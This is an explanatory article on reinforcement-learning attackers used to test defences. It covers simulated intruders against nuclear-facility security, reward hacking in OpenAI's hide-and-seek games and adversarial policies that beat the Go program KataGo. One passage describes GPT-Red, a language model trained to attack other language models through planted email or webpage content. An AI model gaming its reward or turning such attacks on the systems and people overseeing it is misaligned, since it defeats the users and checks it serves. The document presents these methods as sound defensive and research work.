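# Reinforcement learning that discovers unexpected attacks, and its use as a test of system resilience

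## What is a trained attacker, and what does it know at the start?

A trained attacker is a computer program that has learned by trial and error how to defeat a particular system. *Breaking In, Building Better* (Shoman, 2025) describes one from Sandia National Laboratories, a US Department of Energy research laboratory. It started with no explicit instructions in a simulation of an imaginary nuclear facility, and had to work out the rules, the goal and the best way past the protection system by playing the "game" over and over. Engineers build such programs to help defenders. A designer can fix a weakness found in simulation before anyone exploits it in a real building, and can use an attacker that runs the same way every time to compare designs.

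A trained attacker learns through reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning for tasks that require a series of decisions. The *agent* is the program that makes the decisions. The *environment* is the system or simulator it acts in, and the *target* is whatever an attacking agent has to defeat there, such as a guarded building, a computer network, a rival game-player or a language model. At each step the agent receives an *observation*, chooses an *action*, and then receives a new observation and a numerical *reward*. Its *policy*, usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose actions. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward, and in the simplest set-ups the reward is the agent's only indication of what its task is.

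The quantity that training maximises is a total over the whole attempt, and later rewards usually count for less. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 66 papers that apply reinforcement learning to computer security, give the standard form. The agent maximises the expected value of the *discounted return*

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an intruder earns a reward of 1 on reaching a vault and nothing before that. With γ = 0.95, arriving at step 10 is worth 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and arriving at step 40 is worth about 0.13. So the agent comes to prefer the quick route, though nobody mentioned speed. It will also put up with steps that earn nothing, or even cost something, when they lead to a larger reward later, and any attack with several stages depends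 on that.

The *state* is the full condition of the environment at the moment of the observation, including where every guard is, which doors are open, and which machines an intruder already controls. If the observation reveals the state, Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the problem a Markov decision process, and the agent can make a good decision from what it sees now. Chess is close to this. If the observation shows only part of the state, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, and the agent does better with some memory of what it has seen. McFadden and colleagues argue that most security tasks are partially observable, since an attacker may hold stolen credentials that the defender cannot see. The attacker usually lacks information too, such as where a building's alarms are.

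### What "zero-information" leaves in

A *zero-information start* means training from random behaviour, with no human examples and no strategic advice. Training "from scratch" usually means only that the agent starts without knowledge of strategy, so it may still know its situation in detail. *Data-driven optimization of PPS* (Shoman, Evans and Khanna, 2024) sets out the Sandia project's early plan, which assumed an adversary with complete knowledge of the facility, its protective equipment and the location of the target. *Reinforcement Learning for Improved PPS* (Shoman, 2026) describes limiting this knowledge with a "fog" that hides sensors and targets in chosen areas, to represent an intruder with partial knowledge.

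People have already debated how much a trained program knows at the start in the case of games. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts how AlphaGo Zero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned Go by playing against itself and overtook the original AlphaGo after 36 hours. It rediscovered the standard corner openings and then found strategies outside traditional Go knowledge. DeepMind's researchers described this as starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) objects that the program had the rules and a game-specific representation in advance, and that it did not learn its tree search, the procedure for looking ahead through possible moves.

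*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the paper on the successor program AlphaZero, lists what the program was given: perfect knowledge of the rules, a network whose structure matched the grid of the board, the typical number of legal moves (which set the amount of random exploration), and a cap on the length of games. The two sides hardly disagree about these facts, only about what to call them. The narrow reading is the useful one for a trained attacker. Nobody supplied the strategy, so a surprising attack can't be a copy of a human one, though people did define the setting in which the agent found it.

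*Self-play* ordinarily means that an agent plays copies of itself, as AlphaGo Zero did, or that attacker and defender learn against each other. Shoman also uses the term for an agent that learns alone in a simulator, where the defence does not change.

### A ladder of starting knowledge

Starting knowledge comes in degrees. From least to most:

1. The agent has a neural network with random settings, a set of actions and a reward. It can't look ahead, because it has no rules to look ahead with. DeepMind's MuZero comes near this. *Knowledge-Integrated Informed AI for National Security* (2022), which traces how the company pared back the knowledge it gave its programs, reports that MuZero learned four games without knowledge of any of them, by building its own model of how each game responds to a move.

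2. The network is still random, but the agent can consult a simulator before it commits itself, or query the target to see how it would respond. AlphaZero belongs here, since it used the rules to play out possible continuations. For an attacker this is a large advantage: it can rehearse against an exact copy of the defence, which real intruders seldom have.

3. The agent trains on human examples. The original AlphaGo learned from records of human games, with expert knowledge of Go added. An attacker could learn from records of past intrusions in the same way. It would begin competent, and it would also begin close to what people already do.

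4. The agent starts as a pretrained language model, which has absorbed a vast amount of text, some of it about security, and nobody can list exactly what it knows. Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *TRIDENT*, train a model of this kind to plan attacks on simulated networks. They add a guide to the available actions, with the prerequisites and expected outcome of complex ones, and a collection of more than 13,000 records of attackers at work against active defenders.

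The ladder matters mostly for what one can conclude from a discovery, and it doesn't rank attackers by strength. A language model that produces an unfamiliar attack may have taken the idea from its training text, which a randomly initialised network can't have done. Someone who only wants to know whether a design has a hole may not care where the idea came from, because the hole is there either way.

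### What the designer puts in

Even the attacker that starts with the least knowledge gets some information from the actions and reward that people chose for it. For example, Shoman reports adding debris to the simulated facility. Intruders can create debris with certain tools, and it slows movement or reduces visibility. An attacker can't learn to use debris unless the simulator contains it, and including it among the options is already a hint that it might be worth trying.

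The reward gives the agent still more information. In the Sandia work, according to *Dual-Role Agents for Improved Physical Security Design* (Shoman, 2025), the agent generally has to reach one or more objectives without being intercepted, and some maps offer secondary targets. This defines the goal but leaves the method open. But an agent learns little from a reward that arrives only at the end, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice known as *reward shaping*. Christian Llanes, speaking to Sandia Lab News about a project in which drones learned to evade pursuers, said the main challenge of the method was the amount of shaping needed to produce the intended behaviour. Each added reward is in effect advice to the agent, and the advice can be bad. McFadden and colleagues give the example of a network defender that scores well by locking every account.

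Published work is often vague about these details. Of the 66 papers in the same review, only 27 fully specified the states, actions, rewards and transitions (how the environment changes in response to an action). Another 35 specified them partly, and four didn't specify them at all. The state was unclear in 22 papers and the reward in ten. Readers of the other 39 papers can't establish exactly what the agent had to work with, which is a reason to be cautious about claims that it worked something out for itself.

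A careful designer writes a *threat model*, which states what an attacker may know, reach and do. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other language models. Each training environment has a threat model that specifies what GPT‑Red controls, such as the body of an email, a banner on a webpage or part of a file, and what counts as a successful attack. A success rate is hard to interpret without this information, because an attacker that can alter one email poses a different test from one that can alter the whole mailbox, even if both succeed half the time.

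### People, scripts and exact search

Traditionally, a system's owner hires a *red team*, a group of specialists who try to break the system with the owner's permission. People can notice things that no simulator includes, but they are slow and expensive. OpenAI found that human exercises took too long to keep up with new models and could not produce attacks in the volume and variety needed to train a defence. GPT‑Red broke the model GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, though these figures don't account for the effort behind each attempt. *Automated Adversary Emulation for Cyber-Physical Systems via Reinforcement Learning* also describes human red-teaming as expensive for systems in which computers control machinery.

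Shoman (2025) points out in *Model-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Improved Physical Security Design* that human judgement enters at every step of the standard process for designing nuclear security and "naturally limits the scope of possible scenarios considered". A trained attacker that starts with random actions doesn't share human experts' habits, but it can't discover attacks that depend on anything its simulator omits. This is a good reason to use it alongside a red team rather than in place of one.

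Scripted attackers are programs too, but a person wrote their strategy by hand. The network simulator in the experiments of McFadden and colleagues has two: B-Line, which heads straight for the most important server, and Meander, which tries to compromise the whole network on the way. Scripts are easy to run and repeat, and anyone can read them to see what they do. But a defence can do well against a script just by learning that script. Masukawa and colleagues observe that researchers have tested learned network defenders almost exclusively against fixed attackers like these, so good scores don't show how the same defenders would fare against an opponent that adapts.

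Some problems can be solved without learning. PathTrace, one of the physical-security tools that the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has reviewed, uses a facility's layout and figures for detection and delay to represent the building as a weighted graph. Shoman explains that it then finds the most vulnerable path with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a graph. The answer is exact for that graph. A trained attacker isn't guaranteed to find the exact answer, so Shoman and colleagues planned to check whether theirs reproduced Dijkstra's result under the same constraints. However, PathTrace can't change the plan when the alarm goes off. Learning is worth using when the defence reacts, when part of the situation is hidden, or when there are too many possibilities to search through.

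### Resilience, robustness and the attacker as a benchmark

A system is *robust* if it withstands an attack and still does its job. OpenAI notes that a model that does less is naturally harder to attack, but does not count this as useful robustness. Its training rewards the defending models for resisting the attack and finishing their original task.

*Resilience* is wider, and allows for the attacker getting in. Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, define it for computer networks as the ability to recover from an attack with minimal impact on operations. They measure the loss of resilience over a stretch of time as

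ΔR = Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ nⱼ · cost(i, j)

The index i runs over the defender's goals (keeping data secret, keeping services available, keeping records correct), and wᵢ is the weight of each goal, with the weights adding up to 1. The index j runs over the critical servers, nⱼ is the number of times the attacker disrupts server j in that period, and cost(i, j) is the harm each disruption does to goal i. Take one server, one goal and a cost of 1, and suppose the attacker gets through two defences, but the first evicts it after three disruptions and the second after thirty. The resilience losses are 3 and 30, but the *attack success rate*, the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches its goal within the permitted attempts, is the same for both. The length of the period also matters, because a single total for the whole attack does not show whether the system ever recovered. Cadet and colleagues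 found that a tenth of the full run was a good first choice for the length.

Using an attacker as a benchmark means keeping the attacker and its threat model the same, changing the defence, and comparing the results. Cadet and colleagues fix the attacker's strategy and the network for this purpose. Ward, Bott and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing*, do something similar with security robots. A learned intruder watches the robots' patrol and tries to get in unseen within a time limit. Designers can use this test to evaluate a patrol strategy.

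A trained attacker is an awkward benchmark because its skill may be specific to the system it trained on. Shoman reports that the Sandia agent struggles in new facilities without further training. If such an agent fails against a redesigned building, the new design may be better, or the agent's training may not carry over to it. The obvious remedy is to retrain the agent against each design with the same training budget. The training procedure, rather than the agent, then stays constant across designs, and the score is an estimate, probably a low one, of what the strongest attack on each design could achieve. The game-theoretic measure called *exploitability* is based on the same idea.

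## How does trial and error reach attacks that experts miss?

An attacking agent that starts with no information acts at random, and nearly all of its attempts fail. Eventually one succeeds by accident. The training algorithm then raises its estimate of the value of the actions that led to that success, so the agent takes them slightly more often and succeeds slightly more often. After many repetitions, the agent has learned those actions as a strategy. This process doesn't require an explanation of why an attack works, so it can find attacks that no expert can explain.

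### A worked example

Suppose an agent plays an intruder in a simulated building and can take either of two routes to a vault. The short route has two steps, with a 0.7 chance of escaping notice at each. The detour has three steps, with a 0.9 chance at each. Reaching the vault earns a reward of 1, and detection ends the attempt with a reward of 0. The short route succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the detour with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The detour is better, but the agent isn't given these probabilities and has to learn which route to take from its own successes and failures.

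*Q-learning*, a classic reinforcement-learning algorithm, does this by keeping a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. The number estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes that action now and the best-looking actions afterwards. After every step the algorithm corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and "max" takes the highest estimate among the actions a′ available there. As before, γ is the discount factor. The step size α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence.

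In this example, α = 0.5, γ = 1 (no discount), every estimate starts at 0, and the agent takes the short route on two attempts that happen to succeed. On the first pass, the opening step gives no reward and leads to a place where every estimate is 0, so its own estimate stays at 0. The last step gives a reward of 1, so its estimate rises to 0.5. On the second pass, the opening step again gives no reward, but it now leads to a place with an estimate of 0.5, so its own estimate rises halfway there, to 0.25. The last step's estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.75, halfway to 1.

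| Successful passes | Estimate for the opening step | Estimate for the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

Each success passes credit back one action, so an action that brings no immediate reward can still gain value. Failures lower the estimates. With a step size as large as 0.5, the estimates keep fluctuating, but with a small one they settle near the true chances of success. The estimated value of the first action ends up near 0.49 on the short route and 0.729 on the detour, so the agent takes the detour.

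The agent may take the wrong route for a long time first. The detour has more steps, so credit takes longer to reach its first one. The value of that step stays at 0 until the third success, while the value of the short route's first step reaches 0.25 on the second. An agent that always took the action that looked best could settle on the short route early and never learn that the detour was better. Designers therefore make the agent choose at random some of the time, perhaps one choice in ten, and usually lower that share as training goes on.

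Real targets have far too many situations for a table of numbers, so a neural network estimates the values instead. Another family of algorithms adjusts the policy directly. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) explains how this worked in AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program. The program played against earlier versions of itself, and the REINFORCE algorithm made its choices more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. This method is crude because it also reinforces bad moves in won games. It works because, over a huge number of games, bad moves turn up more often in losses.

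### When the first success never comes

This learning depends on an accidental first success, which quickly becomes less likely as attacks get longer. Suppose the agent has five actions to choose from at each step and only one sequence of ten actions works. There are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible sequences, so a simulator that tried a thousand random sequences a second would take about three hours to find the one that works. If the working sequence had twenty actions, it would take about 3,000 years. Until the first success, every Q-learning update leaves its estimate at 0, so the agent learns nothing from its failures. Researchers call this the problem of *sparse reward*.

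One remedy is a *curriculum*, a series of tasks that starts easy and gets harder. The designer could place the agent one step from the goal until it learns the last action, then two steps away, and so on. Each stage would take about five tries, or fifty in all. Self-play provides a curriculum automatically, since the opponent starts as bad as the agent and improves at the same rate. Almost every game also has a winner, so even two random players have something to learn from. An attacker that trains against a finished, competent defence doesn't have this advantage.

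A shaped reward also helps. In the ten-step example, a single extra reward at the halfway point would cut the search to about 3,125 tries for each half. But to put it there, the designer must already know part of the attack. Shaping is better suited to an agent that designs defences, because its progress can be measured without giving away an attack. Shoman describes a second Sandia agent that lays out defences. Its reward uses the intruder's path length averaged over the whole layout, so that every edit changes the score.

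A *novelty bonus* requires less from the designer. The agent gets a small reward for reaching situations it has rarely seen, wherever the goal may be. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, tried this at OpenAI in a simulated play area with movable boxes. The agent moved around and pushed boxes a great deal when the algorithm counted only the boxes' positions. Box movement fell substantially when the algorithm also counted their rotation and speed, or everything the agent could observe. The designer still has to choose which kinds of novelty to reward, because with so much detail almost any situation is new and the bonus no longer guides the agent toward anything useful.

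A *world model* lets an agent learn more from each real try. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm called Dreamer, which learns to predict how its environment will respond to an action. The agent then practises on predicted sequences of 16 steps, and another network estimates the reward that would come after them. The agent also keeps acting in the real environment, and Dreamer uses this new experience to correct its predictions.

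Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer on finding a diamond in the video game Minecraft. A player has to obtain 12 items in sequence, in a new random world each time, within 36,000 steps. Dreamer found diamonds in all ten training runs within 100 million steps, with no human examples and no curriculum. The other algorithms they ran got as far as an iron pickaxe but never found a diamond. The researchers did help Dreamer by making blocks break faster, because an agent that acts partly at random would almost never hold a button down for hundreds of steps in a row.

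Shoman reports that the Sandia team first tried a standard algorithm called PPO for its attacker, had little success, and switched to Dreamer. He describes Dreamer algorithms as less brittle and able to learn from less experience, but harder to implement.

The agent can also learn to skip actions that change nothing. If two of the five actions in the example did nothing at each step, an agent that avoided them would have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences to try instead of 9.8 million. *Efficient RL-based Cache Vulnerability Exploration by Penalizing Useless Agent Actions* (Nakanishi and Akiyama, 2025) tested this on an attacker that infers a secret from small differences in how fast a processor's memory cache responds. Between 16% and 43% of the attacker's actions left the cache unchanged, depending on the design. The paper added a small penalty for each such action.

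The gains were much smaller than expected from the arithmetic. Training time fell by about 5% on average and by 28% in the best case, but rose by 57% in the worst. Nakanishi and Akiyama suspect that the penalty caused that increase by discouraging actions the attack needed. For example, an attacker may have to make sure that the cache is empty, but if it already is, this step changes nothing and would be penalized.

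### Why experts are surprised

The best-known surprise from a trained program is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016. Professional commentators took the move for a mistake. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of anyone using it at 1 in 10,000. Dean explains that this number comes from a network that first learned to imitate about 30 million moves by strong human players. The figure therefore measures how likely such a player was to choose the move.

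AlphaGo produced its famous surprise move after starting from human examples. During a game it searched through possible continuations. One network, trained to imitate human players, suggested moves, and a second evaluated the positions they led to. The second network had learned from 30 million games that AlphaGo played against itself, so its evaluation could outweigh the first network's preference for moves a human would play. People can find surprising moves too. In the fourth game, Lee played one that Google DeepMind rates as being as improbable as AlphaGo's, and it helped him win.

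#### Habit and convention

People who learn from other people pick up their conventions as well as their knowledge. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human Go players have agreed with a self-taught program's choices much more often since 2017, when such a program became public. Players could evidently make many of the program's moves once they had seen them. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes the top player Ke Jie on thousands of years of Go tactics, just after he lost 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo: "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong". A few months later AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, beat that version 89–11, though the two programs differed in more than their training data.

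An agent that learns without human examples can still rediscover what people already know. AlphaZero never saw a human game, yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that its network represented many familiar human chess concepts. Some human conventions are good chess, so a program that plays enough games will find them too.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess knowledge that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the line of play it chose from the lines it rejected. They kept a pattern only if training on positions that exemplified it improved an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and if the pattern fitted AlphaZero's own games better than games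 between grandmasters.

Four grandmasters, all with current or past world championship titles, then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried a fresh set. In total, they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero's plan included giving up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which are together worth less, and then bringing out more pieces. When players sacrifice a queen, it is normally for an immediate gain.

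The study offers some encouragement that experts can learn from a trained program, but it included only four players. All of them had the lesson, so there was no comparison group, and the lesson may simply have primed them to look for odd moves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the preprint of the same work, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) suggest possible reasons why AlphaZero plays differently. Human players learn rules of thumb for the opening, such as controlling the centre and getting the king to safety, and these rules affect which moves they consider. People also choose moves that might confuse a human opponent or finish a won game quickly. AlphaZero trained against itself, with no penalty for winning slowly.

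#### More practice than a person can get

After learning from human games, AlphaGo's move-choosing network won 11% of its games against Pachi, an older Go program. After more than a million games of self-play, it won 85%, according to Dean. A person playing ten games a day would need about 270 years to play a million.

Such programs owe their strength to more than fast calculation during play. AlphaZero learned in training which positions were worth examining. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reports that it beat Stockfish, a conventional chess program, while searching 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

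#### Plans that look bad until late

Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, writes that the stone from move 37 was in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. People tend to drop a plan that starts badly. But if a move loses 50 points and opens the way to one worth 400, Q-learning without a discount eventually values the first move at 350, and the agent takes it.

In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether a machine learning by trial and error could find a strategy that people miss. Players made ten moves through a network of links worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach the links worth 400. An agent that used a neural-network form of Q-learning found this strategy in under five minutes. Of 600 people in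 groups without a machine player, one discovered it, and four others learned it from that person.

Some of the gap comes from practice, since the agent trained on 1,000 networks while the first people in each group had six. But people also took paths with three losses much less often than they would have by choosing at random, so their instincts hurt them on this task. The strategy wasn't hard to understand, since in nine of the 15 groups that began with machine players, people were still using it four generations of players later. Brinkmann and colleagues designed the task to punish the avoidance of losses, and their participants weren't specialists, so the result is little evidence of how often security experts make the same mistake.

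#### Taking the reward literally

An agent is *reward hacking* when it earns a high reward in a way that its designers didn't intend. Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek games are a good example. Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers played among boxes, ramps and walls. At each step, hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers earned the opposite. The reward function had no term for boxes or ramps.

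After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in over ramps. After only 10 million more, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers were using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then "surfing" the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along whether or not they were touching the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built anything.

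Nobody who thought of the game as hide-and-seek would have tried this. The agents learned only from the reward and the simulator's physics, and neither ruled out surfing. If the play area had represented a real building, the trick would have revealed a flaw in the simulator but nothing about the building. Trying whatever a system allows can also reveal real weaknesses, though, because locks and programs don't always behave as their makers intended.

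### Where the search falls short

None of these methods guarantees the strongest attack. Q-learning with a table converges on the best policy in a Markov decision process only if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. No realistic training run can meet these conditions, and the guarantee generally fails when a neural network replaces the table. In practice, an agent often stops at a *local optimum*, as the intruder who always takes the short route does. No small change would improve such a strategy, although a very different one would be better.

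Small choices in the set-up can determine how far an agent's search gets. Baker and colleagues found that runs with too little experience per update never converged. When they varied the play area less from game to game, fewer of the six stages appeared, and hiders sometimes just carried boxes around as shields. An agent can also reach superhuman strength without a complete search, as attackers trained against the Go program KataGo have shown.

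Nakanishi and Akiyama note that each training run of their attacker yields only one attack, but repeated runs on the same cache design found several fundamentally different ones. Training never converged for one of their 17 designs. A designer should therefore run the training many times and shouldn't treat a failed run as strong evidence of security. A successful attack shows that the simulated system has a hole, but a run can fail either because the defence is good or because the agent never stumbled on its first success. A long lull in training can also mislead. If Baker and colleagues had stopped when the hiders locked the ramps away, they would have concluded that the shelters were safe, but an attack that got in appeared about 270 million games later.

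## What have trained attackers found in Go programs?

An attacker that beats a Go program under the rules the program trained on has found a real weakness. The win can't come from a simulator flaw, as box surfing did, because Go's rules are short and exact and the attacker plays the actual program that people download. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

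The Go attacks grew out of an experiment with simulated humanoid robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained attackers for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Earlier attacks had tampered with what an agent observes, which an opponent can't usually do. These attackers could only move their own bodies. Their movements looked random and uncoordinated, but they beat opponents that had learned through self-play. Further training protected an opponent from one particular attacker, but the same method then produced a new attacker that beat it.

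Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the robots played below human level, so perhaps they lost only because they weren't very good. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns and searches much as AlphaZero does, and its training took more than 15,000 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). Researchers measure its search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is about as good as a top-100 European player without search, and much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits.

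### How the attackers learned

Under the threat model, the attacker could place a stone or pass, like any other player. It could also run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but it couldn't read the network's internal numbers. KataGo stayed fixed. Anyone who can run their own copy of a program has this much access.

Wang and colleagues started the attacker's network with random settings so that it would explore for weaknesses, because a copy of KataGo might just have become a slightly better Go player. But a random player almost never beats KataGo, so the attacker would have had almost no wins to learn from at first. They dealt with this in two ways. They trained the network to also predict things such as who would own each point on the board, so it could learn from games it lost. They also used a curriculum built from the versions of KataGo that its developers publish from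 throughout its training. The attacker began against an early version and moved to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. After the strongest version, the curriculum could let KataGo search more.

Self-play normally trains a network on both sides' moves. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker only on its own moves, because training on KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

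They also changed how the attacker looks ahead. An ordinary search assumes, roughly, that the opponent will find its best reply. The attacker's search instead asks what KataGo's network would actually play. If V(a) is the attacker's chance of winning after reply a, and p(a) is the probability that KataGo's network chooses that reply, then the two methods value a move as

ordinary search: the smallest V(a) among the possible replies

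attacker's search: Σₐ p(a) · V(a)

Suppose a trap wins if KataGo replies wrongly and loses if it replies correctly. Ordinary search gives the trap a value of 0 and drops it. If KataGo's network would reply wrongly nine times in ten, the attacker's search gives the trap a value of 0.9.

The probabilities p(a) describe KataGo without search, so they underestimate its strength when it searches. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search for every reply, but this multiplies the computation by KataGo's search budget. Wang and colleagues mostly used the version without KataGo's search, with 600 visits for the attacker.

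### An early pass and a ring of stones

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It trained for 20.4 GPU-days, using 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the computer rules in these matches give a player no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. The attacker held one small corner and had stray stones in the areas KataGo dominated. When KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and its corner was enough to win.

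Human players would agree that the stray stones were dead, remove them, and award the game to KataGo. Wang and colleagues argue that the loss is more than a technicality, because KataGo had trained under these rules more than under any other set and they had turned off its optional features for playing by human conventions. Even a little search made KataGo less vulnerable. When it used 8 visits, the attacker's win rate fell to 15%, or to 88% if the attacker used the compute-intensive model of KataGo's replies.

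Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo by hand, forbidding it to pass while passing could still change the result. The patched program was about as strong as the original, winning 456 of the 1,000 games they played against each other without search. The first attacker lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program.

The researchers repeated the training against the patched program and got a very different attacker. Training took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search, and 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It did about as well against the original KataGo, winning 97.3% of 1,000 games, so the patch hadn't created the weakness.

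KataGo lost less often when it searched more, but the attacker still won 82% of games at a million visits and 72% at ten million. At ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Each win rate comes from only 50 games, so the true rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from a little under 60% to a little over 80%.

The second attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture.

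KataGo's creator, David Wu, offered an explanation in an interview that Go Magic published in March 2026. A group of stones is safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes. A rule of thumb distinguishes real eyes from false ones by the points around them, but it fails for a group that loops back on itself. People also get this wrong at first, but they learn the exception quickly once someone explains it. Such groups are very rare in KataGo's training games, so the network judges them as if they were ordinary groups. Wu added that nobody is entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

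Wang and colleagues also wrote several simple attacks by hand. One of them, playing white, won almost half its games against the original KataGo, but none worked well against the patched program. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals studied with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

### Beating KataGo and losing to amateurs

The attacker beats KataGo, a Go program that beats professionals. But when Wang and colleagues put the attacker on a public Go server for a month, novices could beat it.

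This circle can't happen if skill in Go is a single number. The Elo system, which chess and Go players use for ratings, assumes that it is. A player rated d points above an opponent should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A score of 97.3% against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points. KataGo is already stronger than any human, so an amateur should have practically no chance against the attacker. Since amateurs do beat the attacker, its results against KataGo must come from a weakness particular to KataGo.

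Wang and colleagues looked for *non-transitivity* as the sign of a real exploit. Results are non-transitive when A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C. Without this test, their wins against KataGo might have shown only that they had found a way to train a strong Go player with less compute, which would be useful but would not reveal a flaw in KataGo.

The circle was also unexpected on theoretical grounds. Idealised forms of self-play provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and some researchers had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve. KataGo's self-play was evidently far from the ideal. Tseng and colleagues suspect that a program that plays only copies of itself has little reason to explore. A copy misjudges rings in the same way, so it is unlikely to exploit the mistake.

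Different versions of KataGo also had different weaknesses. The finished ring attacker did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against a much earlier one. An attack that worked on that early version did poorly against the later ones.

### How close does a learned attacker get to the worst case?

An attacker that wins sets a lower limit on a program's exploitability, because the worst case is at least that bad. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) examined how far the true worst case lies beyond that limit. Their method resembles the one used on KataGo. They fixed one player's strategy and trained an attacker whose search uses that player's own move probabilities. They first tested it on two small games, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, where a computer can calculate the worst case exactly. Attackers with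 neural networks found between 86% and 97% of the exploitability in these games.

The method did worse in a larger form of poker against the very simple strategy of always calling (matching the bet). The learned attacker found 69% of the known worst case, while an older method with a hand-written poker rule found 99%. This case was unusually easy for the older method because its rule happened to assume an opponent who always calls. Still, the result shows that a learned attacker can miss a large part of a simple weakness.

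Timbers and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, also attacked their own replica of AlphaZero. In Go, their attacker learned to beat the replica at every level of search they tried, though it took longer to find the exploit when the replica searched more. Wang and colleagues cite win rates of 90% against the replica without search and 65% at 800 visits. Like the first KataGo attacker, this one exploited the scoring of dead stones at the end of the game. Timbers and colleagues acknowledge that human players would have counted the games as wins for AlphaZero.

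In chess, the attacker beat a version of the replica from early in training but failed against later versions. The researchers think it never found a first win to learn from. The replica wasn't a strong player (its network without search couldn't beat the lowest level of Stockfish), so the attacker's failure is very weak evidence of how secure the replica was.

### Other programs and human players

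Without further training, the ring attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. These rates are low but remarkable for a player that amateurs can beat. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because its search predicted the moves KataGo would make, and the other programs played differently.

People did much better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of Wang's co-authors, studied the attacker's games and learned to play the strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone outside the project. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. Other players have since used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela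 Zero, Sai and FineArt.

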